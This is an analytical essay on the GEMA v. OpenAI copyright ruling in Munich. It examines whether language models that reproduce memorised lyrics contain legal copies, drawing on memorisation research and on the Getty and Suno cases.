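The court replied that the answers were not independent, because OpenAI had trained the models on these lyrics and simple prompts were enough to reproduce them. These facts are mostly undisputed. The remaining legal question is whether a new way of generating text deserves a new standard, and OpenAI would need to explain why a machine trained on a lyric should be treated more favorably than a songwriter who has heard it.

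### What "memorisation" means

According to OpenAI, researchers use the word "memorisation" only for the observation that a model can generate text identical to its training text when given certain prompts. In that sense, it means the same as regurgitation and implies nothing about whether the model stores the text. OpenAI also argued that GEMA, by relying on memorisation, had itself accepted that nobody can infer a fixed copy from a model's answer.

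The parties disagree about how the term "memorization" is used, which is a question of fact, and a technical term cannot decide a legal question. But OpenAI's definition describes an ability, and a model has that ability between prompts as well as during them. GEMA and the court also used the word for a state of the model. The title of a 2025 paper the court cited, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer*, fits poorly with the usage OpenAI described.

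Being able to reproduce a text does not necessarily mean holding a copy of it. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart can perform it on request, and nobody treats the singer's memory as an infringing copy. OpenAI made a related comparison when it likened training to a person enjoying a work, which requires no licence under copyright law. The court accepted that merely analysing a text needs no permission but held that memorising it goes further. The comparison with a person is also weaker for a finished model, because the model is data that a company can duplicate and install on servers in several countries.

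### Altered lyrics

OpenAI said that almost all of GEMA's examples were hallucinations, meaning false or invented text, rather than regurgitation. This is a good reply to GEMA's claim that the models contain all nine lyrics complete and unaltered, but a weaker reply to the ruling, because one answer can contain both regurgitated and invented text. The answer for "Es schneit", for example, had the genuine chorus and invented verses.

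The court had both texts and could compare them to decide the factual question of whether the words matched. On the legal question of whether a partial match is enough, it held that an altered version still infringes if the original elements of the lyric remain recognisable.

OpenAI also wanted the court to judge each answer separately, and pointed out that the text for "36 Grad" came from two prompts. This seems unlikely to help, because the first answer on its own is the exact chorus without the invented verse.

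OpenAI would then have to rely on its other argument, that copyright does not protect such short fragments. The court rejected this argument after examining the metre, rhymes and imagery of each passage. OpenAI's best chance on appeal is probably the 15 words from "Männer", but winning on that passage would only remove it from the case and would not change the court's view of models.

### Inconsistent and provoked answers

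OpenAI argued that GEMA's own exhibits showed the answers were inconsistent. It accused GEMA's lawyers of provoking the answers by testing the prompts several times and by setting up the agents as lyrics experts, which pushed the model off its "neutral course". The court found that such simple questions did not provoke the answers, and it noted that GEMA's second series of queries produced further answers containing the lyrics.

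This is a dispute of fact, and new evidence might help OpenAI more here than on any other point. The judgment does not state how many attempts GEMA needed to obtain the lyrics. If ChatGPT gave a chorus in every second attempt, anyone could recover it. But if it did so only once in 10,000 attempts, OpenAI could fairly object to the finding that simple prompts made the lyrics perceptible "without difficulty", although even that rate would be far too high to be due to chance.

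OpenAI is well placed to provide such figures, because ChatGPT keeps registered users' conversations in their chat history and the company can measure the probability its models assign to each word of a lyric. In court, OpenAI argued that it owed no further explanation because it had comprehensively described how the models work. But a general description does not explain why each of nine particular questions led to a recognisable lyric.

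A low success rate might not be enough either, because under the court's test a copy can still count even if it is difficult to perceive. To benefit fully from better figures, OpenAI would also have to persuade the Higher Regional Court to adopt a narrower test.

### Why a better technical description may not be enough

OpenAI will find it hard to win its appeal by arguing that the court misunderstood how models work, because the court did not decide how they memorise lyrics. The ruling on the models depends on a finding that people can recover the lyrics from them and on a legal test under which this makes the model a copy. A more accurate account of neural networks would have to undermine the finding or the test.

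| OpenAI's objection | Type of dispute | What OpenAI would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The weights reflect patterns from all the data | Partly fact, mainly law | General patterns alone explain the answers, or a copy needs more than dispersed information |
| No identifiable record embodies a lyric | Law | A reproduction requires a separable record |
| Probabilities arise only with a prompt | Law | A copy must exist independently of the request |
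| Randomness is part of the model | Fact | The randomness makes the lyrics unrecoverable in practice |
| A model is not a database | Fact | Nothing that would affect the ruling, since the court did not find that it was one |
| Memorisation means only an observed output | Usage | The ability to produce a text does not amount to its fixation |
| The answers were altered | Fact and law | The matching passages are unprotected or no longer recognisable |
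| The answers were inconsistent and provoked | Fact | Ordinary questions do not return the lyrics, or do so too rarely to matter |

OpenAI's best response is to attack the court's decision not to resolve how the models work internally. The court treated fixation and perceptibility as two requirements but relied on ChatGPT's answers to prove both. OpenAI can argue that this reduces two requirements to one, and that a court cannot find a fixation without determining what is fixed. If the Higher Regional Court agreed, it would need evidence about the models' internal workings, and OpenAI's technical account would become directly relevant.

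GEMA can reasonably answer that courts often infer something they can't observe from its effects, and that the lyrics had no other plausible source. But this shows only that the weights contain the information. Whether that counts as a physical fixation is still a legal question, and OpenAI's argument is strongest on that question.

### Reactions to the charge

Public comment on OpenAI's technical objections appears to have come mainly from lawyers, not computer scientists. Andres Guadamuz comes closest to OpenAI's position. On TechnoLlama he objects to describing memorisation as storage and to saying that the model contains the texts. But he considers it uncontroversial that models can memorise training data, and he accepts that reproduction took place here, "albeit at a minimal level". He thinks the evidence has to come from the model's answers, because copyright gives authors control over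 reproduction, not memorisation.

His criticism of the word "storage" barely weakens the judgment, which does not depend on that word. OpenAI might welcome his compromise, even though it would lose over the nine lyrics, because training would be legally safe as long as the model's answers do not reproduce the works.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the London ruling supports OpenAI. Guadamuz sees a major conflict between the two courts over storage, and The Freelance reports that the later Munich ruling against Suno directly contradicted the London ruling. Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to the evidence.

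The last reading fits the English judgment best. The judge accepted that memorisation can occur, but Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the weights contained any of its pictures. OpenAI can therefore cite the case for its general description of how models learn, but not as a decision about a model that returns protected works in response to simple requests.

German legal scholars disagree about copies in models. Förster (2026), a law professor, notes partial agreement with the Regional Court on this point and cites an article by Hofmann that largely approves its view. The court conceded that no prevailing opinion had clearly emerged. It suspected that writers disagree partly because they assume different facts, with some thinking of copies used only for analysis and others of copies that remain in the model.

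Similar confusion could affect the debate about the appeal. The court found only that two models contain nine lyrics, but Preiss and Hersey describe the ruling as holding that earlier ChatGPT models "are a copy of the training data". *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)* (Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi, 2026) likewise summarises it as finding that AI training creates relevant reproductions inside generative models, without limiting this to memorised works. OpenAI's argument that models learn general patterns would be a powerful answer to the claim that a model is a copy of all its training data, but the court did not make that claim.

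## What research shows about training text in a model's weights

Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4's weights, but researchers have spent years testing models that anyone can download. Their experiments bear on most of the factual claims that GEMA and OpenAI made in Munich, including those about whether general patterns can explain a word-for-word answer and whether a company can remove a text from a finished model.

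Much of the recent work comes from a group around the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote an article that the Munich court cited. Mark Lemley, a law professor and frequent co-author, has represented AI companies in copyright suits, so the group does not obviously lean towards either party. Still, several of the studies below share authors, so they are not fully independent of one another.

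### How researchers measure memorisation

OpenAI told the Regional Court that researchers use "memorisation" only for a model's ability to generate training text, but the literature does not support this. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, which concerns the model's output. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on reducing verbatim copying, also describes memorisation as storing and reproducing text. OpenAI's usage has some basis, because researchers usually have to measure memorisation through what a model generates. Under the formal definition in *Obliviate* (2025), for example, a text counts as memorised if the model, given its opening tokens, would generate the rest with a probability above a chosen threshold.

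The simplest test is to compare a model's output with its known training data and look for long matches, since short ones prove little. According to Cooper, the accepted minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. He criticises a study of novels that counted five-word matches, noting that a model could have either memorised a phrase like "two cups on the table" or put it together from ordinary English.

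The five lyrics that ChatGPT returned at length almost certainly meet the 50-token minimum, as do the 75 words of "Über den Wolken". The 35 words of "Es schneit" are close to the minimum and may meet it, because German words tend to split into more tokens than English ones. The 25 words of "36 Grad" probably fall short, and the 15 words of "Männer" almost certainly do. The evidence for those two songs is weaker but not worthless, because the minimum guards against chance matches when researchers search huge amounts of output for any match at all, whereas GEMA asked for one named passage and received it.

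A control shows how many matches to expect from text that the model has never seen. In Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predated the end of a model's training and 5,000 from later entries. They gave the model, OLMo 2 32B, the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word:

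| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, text from the training data | Exact matches, later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | about 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | about 0.04% |

Good guessing accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens and almost none at 50. The one later passage that matched at 50 tokens turned out not to be new text.

A chatbot can repeat a text the user gives it equally well whether the text was in its training data or was written yesterday, so its success isn't evidence of memorisation. The same is true of OpenAI's riddle, since similar clues would also lead a model to the chorus of a new song. The matching control for GEMA's prompts would be to ask for the lyrics of a song released after training ended, and a model could then only refuse or make up the words.

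OpenAI could cite two 2025 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, to question whether extraction proves memorisation. Both argue that models can complete real texts word for word without having trained on those exact texts. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen texts had close duplicates in the training data. The two papers are of little use to OpenAI here anyway, because the company does not dispute that it trained its models on the nine lyrics.

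A failed attempt to extract a text from a model does not show that the text is absent, since another prompt might have worked. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of measurement. Prompting a model with the beginning of a training text gives a loose upper limit on what somebody could recover from it. Trying to recover the text without that opening gives a loose lower limit. GEMA's questions are closer to the second kind, so they are more likely to have understated than overstated what the models retain.

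### A passage of 35 tokens

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate the probability that it would produce a given passage without waiting for it to do so. They run the original text through the model once and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to each correct next token.

Take a passage of 35 tokens, which is about 26 words of English. If every correct token has the same probability, the results are:

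| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts needed on average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 70% | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | about 2.5% | 40 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10³⁵ | 10 |

Perplexity expresses the same information per token, so that researchers can compare passages of different lengths. For a passage of *n* tokens with probability *P*:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*n*)

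A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. A perplexity close to 1 means the model gives nearly all the probability to the token that comes next. Predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, can also have a low perplexity, which is another reason to compare the result with unseen text of the same kind.

In real passages the probabilities vary from token to token. If 34 of the 35 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has only 0.1, the probability of reproducing the whole passage exactly is 7%, down from 70% when all 35 are at 0.99. Most answers would then contain a wrong word, so a test that accepts only perfect copies would miss them, even though a listener would recognise the song in many of them.

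The same weights can produce a passage at very different rates, depending on how tokens are chosen. In the 0.9 row, ordinary sampling produces the passage about once in 40 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces it every time, because a token with a probability of 90% is always the most probable. Temperature also changes the rate. If each correct token has only one alternative, with a probability of 10%, the passage appears in about 65% of attempts at a temperature of 0.5 and in about one in 24,000 at a temperature of 2.

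By contrast, if each correct token had a probability of 0.1, even greedy decoding would return the passage only if the correct token ranked first at all 35 steps, while the other tokens shared 90% of the probability each time. A model that retained no trace of the text would be very unlikely to return the passage this way.

GEMA and OpenAI dispute how the model relates to decoding, and the research is closer to GEMA's account. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the model as a fixed set of probabilities and decoding as a separate procedure for choosing among them. Its qualifications help OpenAI a little. Differences in hardware or numerical precision can change which token ranks first, and some commercial systems send different prompts through different parts of a network. A company can also train a model further, as OpenAI says it does, so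 the weights are fixed when the model is used but can change later.

### The studies cited in the ruling

LG München I cited three works, all from GEMA's exhibits, for its finding that models can memorise training data. The oldest is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) by Nicholas Carlini and eleven colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The group tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

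Carlini's team had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as low perplexity. The team then checked 1,800 of the most suspicious passages and found memorised training text in 604 of them. Because the passages were selected this way, the proportion, about a third, shows how well the ranking worked, not how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorised.

The study showed that OpenAI's type of model can retain particular texts, but it cannot show how often GPT-4 does so. Carlini has warned against reading too much into such work. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), he pointed out that these experiments focus on personal information, do not describe average behaviour and give minimum figures instead of estimates.

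The second work, by Yang and colleagues (2024), is about models that write computer code. The court relied on it when discussing model size and repetition. Code contains much standard text that programmers copy between projects, so the study was weak support for a finding about songs, though later research on books is consistent with that finding. The third work, *The Files are in the Computer* by Cooper and Grimmelmann, explains the technical research to lawyers.

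The best-known follow-up, by Nasr and colleagues (2023), recovered training text from several models, including one behind ChatGPT, but the court's discussion of memorisation does not cite it. Lemley and Cooper quote the study's estimate that verbatim training text takes up about 10% of a model's capacity. They also report estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and warn that each figure holds only for a particular model, dataset and method. GEMA's figure of at least 1% lies within this range, but this does not show that it holds for GPT-4.

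### Books in downloadable models

GPT-2 was tiny by the standards of 2024, so Llama 3.1 70B is a better stand-in for the models in the Munich case. Meta released it in July 2024, two months after GPT-4o came out, with 70 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested it and 13 other models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several companies used for training.

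The researchers took 100 tokens starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as recoverable if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. A 50-token passage reaches that threshold only if the model gives the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

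To check the threshold, the researchers applied the same test to books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book of essays, Phi 4 could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech.

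The share of a book that the researchers could recover varied enormously, as the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel and Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* show:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages with a probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
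| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Both books were in the training data of all three models. In random samples from Books3, the researchers could recover only about 0.6% of passages from Llama 3.1 70B, and less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books. But the same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

OpenAI has called regurgitation a "rare bug". It may well be rare across a whole training set and still be common for the most famous works in it. A developer can learn from an average how large the problem is overall, but almost nothing about a particular song such as "Atemlos".

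In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and decoded its output without randomness. The model generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match according to Lemley and Cooper. Many of the differences were in formatting or American spelling.

In a similar procedure with the first sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different story but used the names of Kadrey's characters, which the prompt had not mentioned. It had learned something about the book without retaining its wording, which is what OpenAI says its models do with all their training data.

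These two results are the best available test of OpenAI's main technical argument. In the same training process, one model learned general information from one novel and retained nearly every word of another. General patterns of English are not enough for a model to reproduce 304 pages of a particular book, so OpenAI's description is accurate for most training text but wrong for some of it.

Lemley and Cooper report that Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also recovered copyrighted book text from several companies' commercial products, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

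### Memorised but out of reach

The 2026 experiments complicate GEMA and OpenAI's shared assumption that memorised text is text somebody can recover. Cooper and colleagues paired four older books that were in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors that were not. They removed quotations from earlier works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in one of the later novels. The most probable remaining passage in each later book showed how probable an author's usual style and subject could make a passage without memorisation.

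These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for a passage of 50 tokens. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of three of the older books: 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. There was effectively no evidence that it had memorised the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

Users could not, in practice, extract most of this memorised text. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, the researchers could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if they allowed small differences.

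GEMA's lawyers obtained recognisable text from the nine lyrics by typing a few questions, so those lyrics are not inaccessible in this sense. But the genuine verses that ChatGPT replaced with invented ones might be. The model may have assigned the genuine verse of "36 Grad" a far higher probability than an unknown verse, and yet one far too low for ChatGPT ever to output it. GEMA would then be right that the models retained more than they returned, though wrong to claim that only decoding kept the rest from appearing.

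Haviv and colleagues also object that, in experiments of this kind, the researchers already have the text and put some of it in the prompt, as when they use one part of *The Great Gatsby* to obtain another. Recovering a passage this way depends on prior knowledge as well as on the model. Lemley and Cooper answer that the prompt determines only whether memorised text becomes visible, and that proper controls rule out the prompt as its source. The controls support this answer, since the same kind of prompt from an unseen novel did not produce that novel's next 50 tokens. The objection applies even less to GEMA's questions, which supplied no lyrics.

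### Repetition, size and capacity

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorisation. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages, a process called deduplication. Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

GEMA argued in court that OpenAI could train a model on a data set from which it had effectively removed the duplicates. The research supports GEMA in part, since deduplication clearly helps, but some memorized text remains even after a tenfold reduction. Famous lyrics are also difficult to deduplicate. They appear on many websites with different line breaks, spelling and surrounding text, so a program that looks for exact copies will miss many of them. Even if it found them all, the developer would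 still have to decide whether to keep one copy.

Larger models generally memorise more. In the experiments on books, Llama 3.1 70B retained much more of *We Were Eight Years in Power* than Llama 3.1 8B did. But size alone does not predict how much of a given work a model memorises. At the 50% level, researchers could recover slightly more of *Sandman Slim* from Pythia 12B than from Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost six times as large.

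According to *ParaPO*, memorisation arises in standard training and tends to increase as models get better at language. This counts against GEMA's allegation that OpenAI deliberately designed its training to memorise specific content. Haviv and colleagues review theoretical proofs that, for certain learning tasks, a model cannot perform well without retaining information about individual examples. They caution that the proofs do not establish what kind of information this is, so it need not be an author's wording.

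Research on capacity addresses the argument that a model is too small to contain its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-family models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, a small fraction of the many terabytes of text that developers use to train such models.

The nine lyrics, at about 20 kilobytes, would use the capacity of around 44,000 parameters. Even GPT-2 had more than 30,000 times as many. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits per parameter as a constant for commercial systems, because Morris's team worked with small models under special conditions. But the songs would still fit easily if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

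### Experiments with song lyrics

Lyrics are good candidates for memorisation because they rhyme, their choruses repeat, and fans copy them all over the internet. *Beyond English* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on popular songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean, but not German. The prompts gave the title and the singer and asked for the lyrics, much as GEMA's did.

GPT-4o refused every request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, refused 94% of requests for English lyrics when the researchers asked in English, but only 20% of those for Chinese lyrics. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Meta's Llama-3-70B usually answered, and their answers mixed genuine and invented text. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate how much of the text was invented:

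| Model | English songs | French songs | Chinese songs | Korean songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 23% | 41% | 35% | 86% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27% | 76% | 89% | 79% |

The mixture of real and invented lines in GEMA's evidence is therefore normal for language models and does not suggest that the lawyers did anything unusual. The figures also fit the view that models memorise more in languages with more training text, though differences in safety training may account for some of the gap. Chen's team did not test songs released after the models were trained as a control, and an AI model's estimate of how much text is invented is only a rough measure.

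GPT-4o's refusals do not contradict GEMA's results with the same model, because a refusal shows only how OpenAI has trained or configured a chatbot to respond, not whether the lyrics are in the weights. GEMA had used custom agents with the role of a lyrics expert, and OpenAI may have changed the product between the two tests. The different results give some support to OpenAI's complaint that the role affected the model's behaviour. They also show why counting an ordinary chatbot's answers is a poor way to measure memorisation.

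### Finding and removing a text

Strictly speaking, OpenAI still appears to be right that nobody can make a trained model unlearn a text. According to Lemley and Cooper, researchers generally cannot say which weights hold a given training text, and the companies that build the models do not know either. *ParaPO* cites Huang and colleagues (2024) as finding that models encode such text across many parameters, which makes it difficult to remove one text without affecting others.

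There are nevertheless methods for making a model less likely to repeat training text. *ParaPO* proposes further training that discourages verbatim reproduction, and *Obliviate* proposes what it calls "unmemorization" of protected works. Both aim to leave the model's general abilities intact. OpenAI told the court that it adjusts its weights to prevent answers that repeat training text, so its claim about unlearning cannot mean that it has no influence over the weights.

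Suppressing a text is easier than proving that it has gone. After such training, a lyric's probability might fall from 70% to 10⁻¹⁵. No user would ever see it, but it could still be far more probable than a lyric of the same length that was not in the training data, and by the standard of Cooper and colleagues the model would still have memorised it. The company could not prove the removal by showing that a thousand prompts had failed to produce the lyric, because another prompt might succeed. The only certain way to remove a text is to train a new model without it, which costs far more than adjusting an old one.

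The difficulty of locating a lyric in the weights is consistent with OpenAI's statement that no identifiable record embodies it, but it does not support the further claim that the weights contain only general patterns. Llama 3.1 can reproduce text from *Harry Potter*, even though researchers cannot point to the part of the model that holds it.

### What the evidence supports

The research favours GEMA on the central factual question. Language models can retain particular texts in their weights, and if a model responds to a simple question with a long passage that matches a text, that is good evidence that it has retained the text. The research gives less support to several of GEMA's broader claims, and some of OpenAI's statements are accurate.

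| Claim | Made by | What the research indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The models retained the lyrics | GEMA | Well supported for long matches, less so for "36 Grad" and "Männer" |
| All nine lyrics are in the models complete and unaltered | GEMA | Not shown; models often memorise only parts of a work |
| The variation in answers comes from decoding | GEMA | Largely right, but decoding need not explain every invented verse |
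| Memorisation affects at least 1% of the training data | GEMA | Possible, but estimates vary widely and none covers GPT-4 |
| The weights reflect patterns from all the data | OpenAI | Right for most training text, incomplete for memorised passages |
| Regurgitation is rare | OpenAI | Plausible on average, unreliable for famous works |
| Nobody can make a model unlearn a text | OpenAI | Right for verified removal, too broad if it includes suppression |

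Some questions about the nine songs remain open because only OpenAI has the models' weights. With access, an expert could calculate the probability the models assign to every line, including the verses that ChatGPT never returned correctly, and compare the results with those for German songs written after the models were trained. This would show how much of each lyric GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised, and whether the 15 words of "Männer" came from memorisation or a good guess. OpenAI has removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT, so outsiders can no longer repeat GEMA's questions to it there.

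The expert would also need OpenAI's training records to find out how many copies of each lyric the models were trained on. Even with those records and access to every weight in the model, nobody could yet identify which weights store "Atemlos".

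## Whether recoverable text makes a model a legal copy

Nobody can identify the weights that hold "Atemlos", but a simple question gets ChatGPT to produce much of its text. GEMA and OpenAI would still disagree about whether the model is a reproduction even if they agreed on all the facts: that the model retained the words, that the words are spread across its weights, and that users can obtain them by asking. EU law does not explain what makes retained information a copy, so courts need a test.

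Under the Munich Regional Court's test, a model contains a copy of a work if people can recover a recognisable part of the work from it. OpenAI wants courts to require an identifiable set of data that embodies the work. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a third test, under which a model contains a copy only if extracting the work is "straightforward".

The tests agree about ordinary files and about works that leave little trace in a model. They differ on what lies between:

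| Example | Recoverability | Definable record | Ease of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MP3 file of a song | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| The first *Harry Potter* novel in Llama 3.1 70B, which returns nearly all of it | Copy | No copy | Copy |
| A passage that a model returns only once in 1,000 random attempts | Copy | No copy | Probably no copy |
| A passage that a model has memorised but in practice never returns | Unclear | No copy | No copy |
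| Most of *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B | No copy | No copy | No copy |

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The main judgment in favour of an AI company on this question comes from London, where Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped most of its copyright case during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the disputed pictures. Getty kept a trade mark claim over watermarks in generated pictures, which succeeded to a small extent, and one copyright claim.

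That claim relied on provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 on trade in pirated goods. Sections 22 and 23 prohibit importing an "infringing copy" or dealing in one commercially, if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article because making them had involved copying its photographs. On this argument, the weights did not have to retain any of the photographs.

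Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file on a server can be an infringing copy. But she held that the article must be a copy, meaning it must contain the work or have contained it at some point. An earlier English case about PlayStation consoles had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held part of a game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs. According to a passage of the judgment that Lemley and Cooper quote, the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images".

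In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to take this question to the Court of Appeal. Lemley and Cooper's 2026 article still cites her judgment as the English position.

### How far London and Munich conflict

Lemley and Cooper describe the two outcomes as opposite, but add that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. Imagining each court deciding on the other's evidence is one way to see how much these differences matter.

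The Munich court would probably have reached the same result as the English judge if it had been given Getty's evidence. GEMA won because ChatGPT returned the lyrics, whereas Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. Getty did recover its trade mark, and Haviv and colleagues report that it did so by imitating the exact grammar and structure of its own picture captions. A model is likely to memorise a watermark that appears on a huge number of pictures, but recovering the watermark does not prove that the model memorised any one photograph.

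It is harder to predict how the English judge would have decided on GEMA's evidence. English law treats storing a work electronically as copying it, and she accepted that models can memorise. If a model does contain the work, a rule that the article must contain it would not protect the model. But she described the weights as the product of learned patterns, and a judge who takes that as a complete description could find for OpenAI even after seeing the lyrics.

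Both courts also decline to treat a model as a copy merely because somebody copied works to train it, which helps AI companies. The English judge rejected that theory, and the Munich court distinguishes the copies made for the training data from those that remain in the model. The courts therefore disagree mostly about how to describe a neural network. Their disagreement would become one of law if the Court of Appeal held that weights can never contain a work. Even then, the Munich judges would not have to follow that ruling, since the United Kingdom has left the EU and the English case depended on a statute about imported articles.

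### The Suno ruling: words in, music out

The Munich chamber that had ruled against OpenAI considered the question again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) found that versions 3.5 and 4 contained copies of five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth. This time GEMA's claim covered only the music and expressly excluded the lyrics.

This allowed a different experiment. In the OpenAI case, GEMA had supplied a title and received lyrics. For Suno, its staff and lawyers typed in the complete original lyrics with the title and a style, and received music. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so the number of recordings was twice the number of prompts:

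| Song | Style requested | Identical prompts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German popular song) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latin pop | 4 | 8 |

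GEMA submitted one recording per song, choosing the one that showed the infringement most strikingly. At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges played all the recordings, along with the originals.

Suno objected that GEMA had steered the model towards the originals, because lyrics dictate a song's rhythm and melodic contour. The court agreed that words influence where stresses fall and how long some notes last. But they do not determine pitch, intervals, chords or tempo, and a composer can set the same text as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. This reasoning is convincing for melody and harmony, but less so for rhythm. Suno had also weakened its objection by explaining that a model learns statistical links between a work's metadata, such as its title or lyrics, and its musical properties. Suno said that when a user enters metadata that are rare in the training data, the output mostly has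 similar musical properties. This comes close to describing how someone would retrieve a particular song.

The court also cited a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, who gave music generators nonsense verses that copied only the sound, rhyme and cadence of famous lyrics. They found that Suno's model was especially prone to producing music very close to the original, even without the real lyrics.

Suno's complaint about the number of attempts deserves more attention than the court gave it. The judges reasoned that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the output, because the weights and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition does raise the chance of getting a rare result at least once. If one recording in 100 resembled the original, the chance of getting at least one such recording would be about 97% in 352 attempts but only about 8% in eight. The evidence for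 "Atemlos" is therefore compatible with a much lower success rate than the evidence for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing music, and the court considered one recording per song enough. That is defensible if the test is whether a song can be recovered, but the court would have needed the success rate to judge how easily it can be.

### What the Suno ruling adds

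The chamber repeated much of its earlier reasoning, so the ruling is not independent support for GEMA's position, but it does repair a weak point. In the OpenAI case, LG München I had defined memorisation as a complete transfer of training data into the parameters, although ChatGPT had returned only parts of some lyrics. The court now explains that "complete" does not refer to quantity. Under this reading, a model can memorise a work partly and inexactly, as long as it takes over some of the content and not just patterns and correlations.

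The court needed this flexibility for music. To turn a recording into tokens, software splits it into fragments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and describes the properties of each, discarding detail by design. An exact copy is hard to imagine after that, so the court looked for recognisable music. It noted that research on image models also accepts a very small difference between pixels.

Two of Suno's technical arguments failed because they concerned the whole training set. Suno said its parameters could not hold even 1% of the data, and it asked why the model would have stored these six songs in particular. The court answered that only the six songs mattered and that GEMA did not have to explain the selection.

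The judges also refused to appoint an expert on whether the songs were in the model. They said that whether weights can be a reproduction is a legal question, and that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation of how the recordings came about. This refusal may be vulnerable on appeal because, although the legal question is for judges, an expert could have measured how strongly the model favoured the original melodies. The parties in this case agreed that the networks are deterministic and that chance enters only when the software picks a token, which OpenAI had disputed.

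The ruling goes further than the OpenAI judgment because it prohibits Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States. The court based its jurisdiction on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. When the legislature introduced the rule in the 1960s, it gave the example of a promoter who moved from town to town. The court held that the rule also applies across borders.

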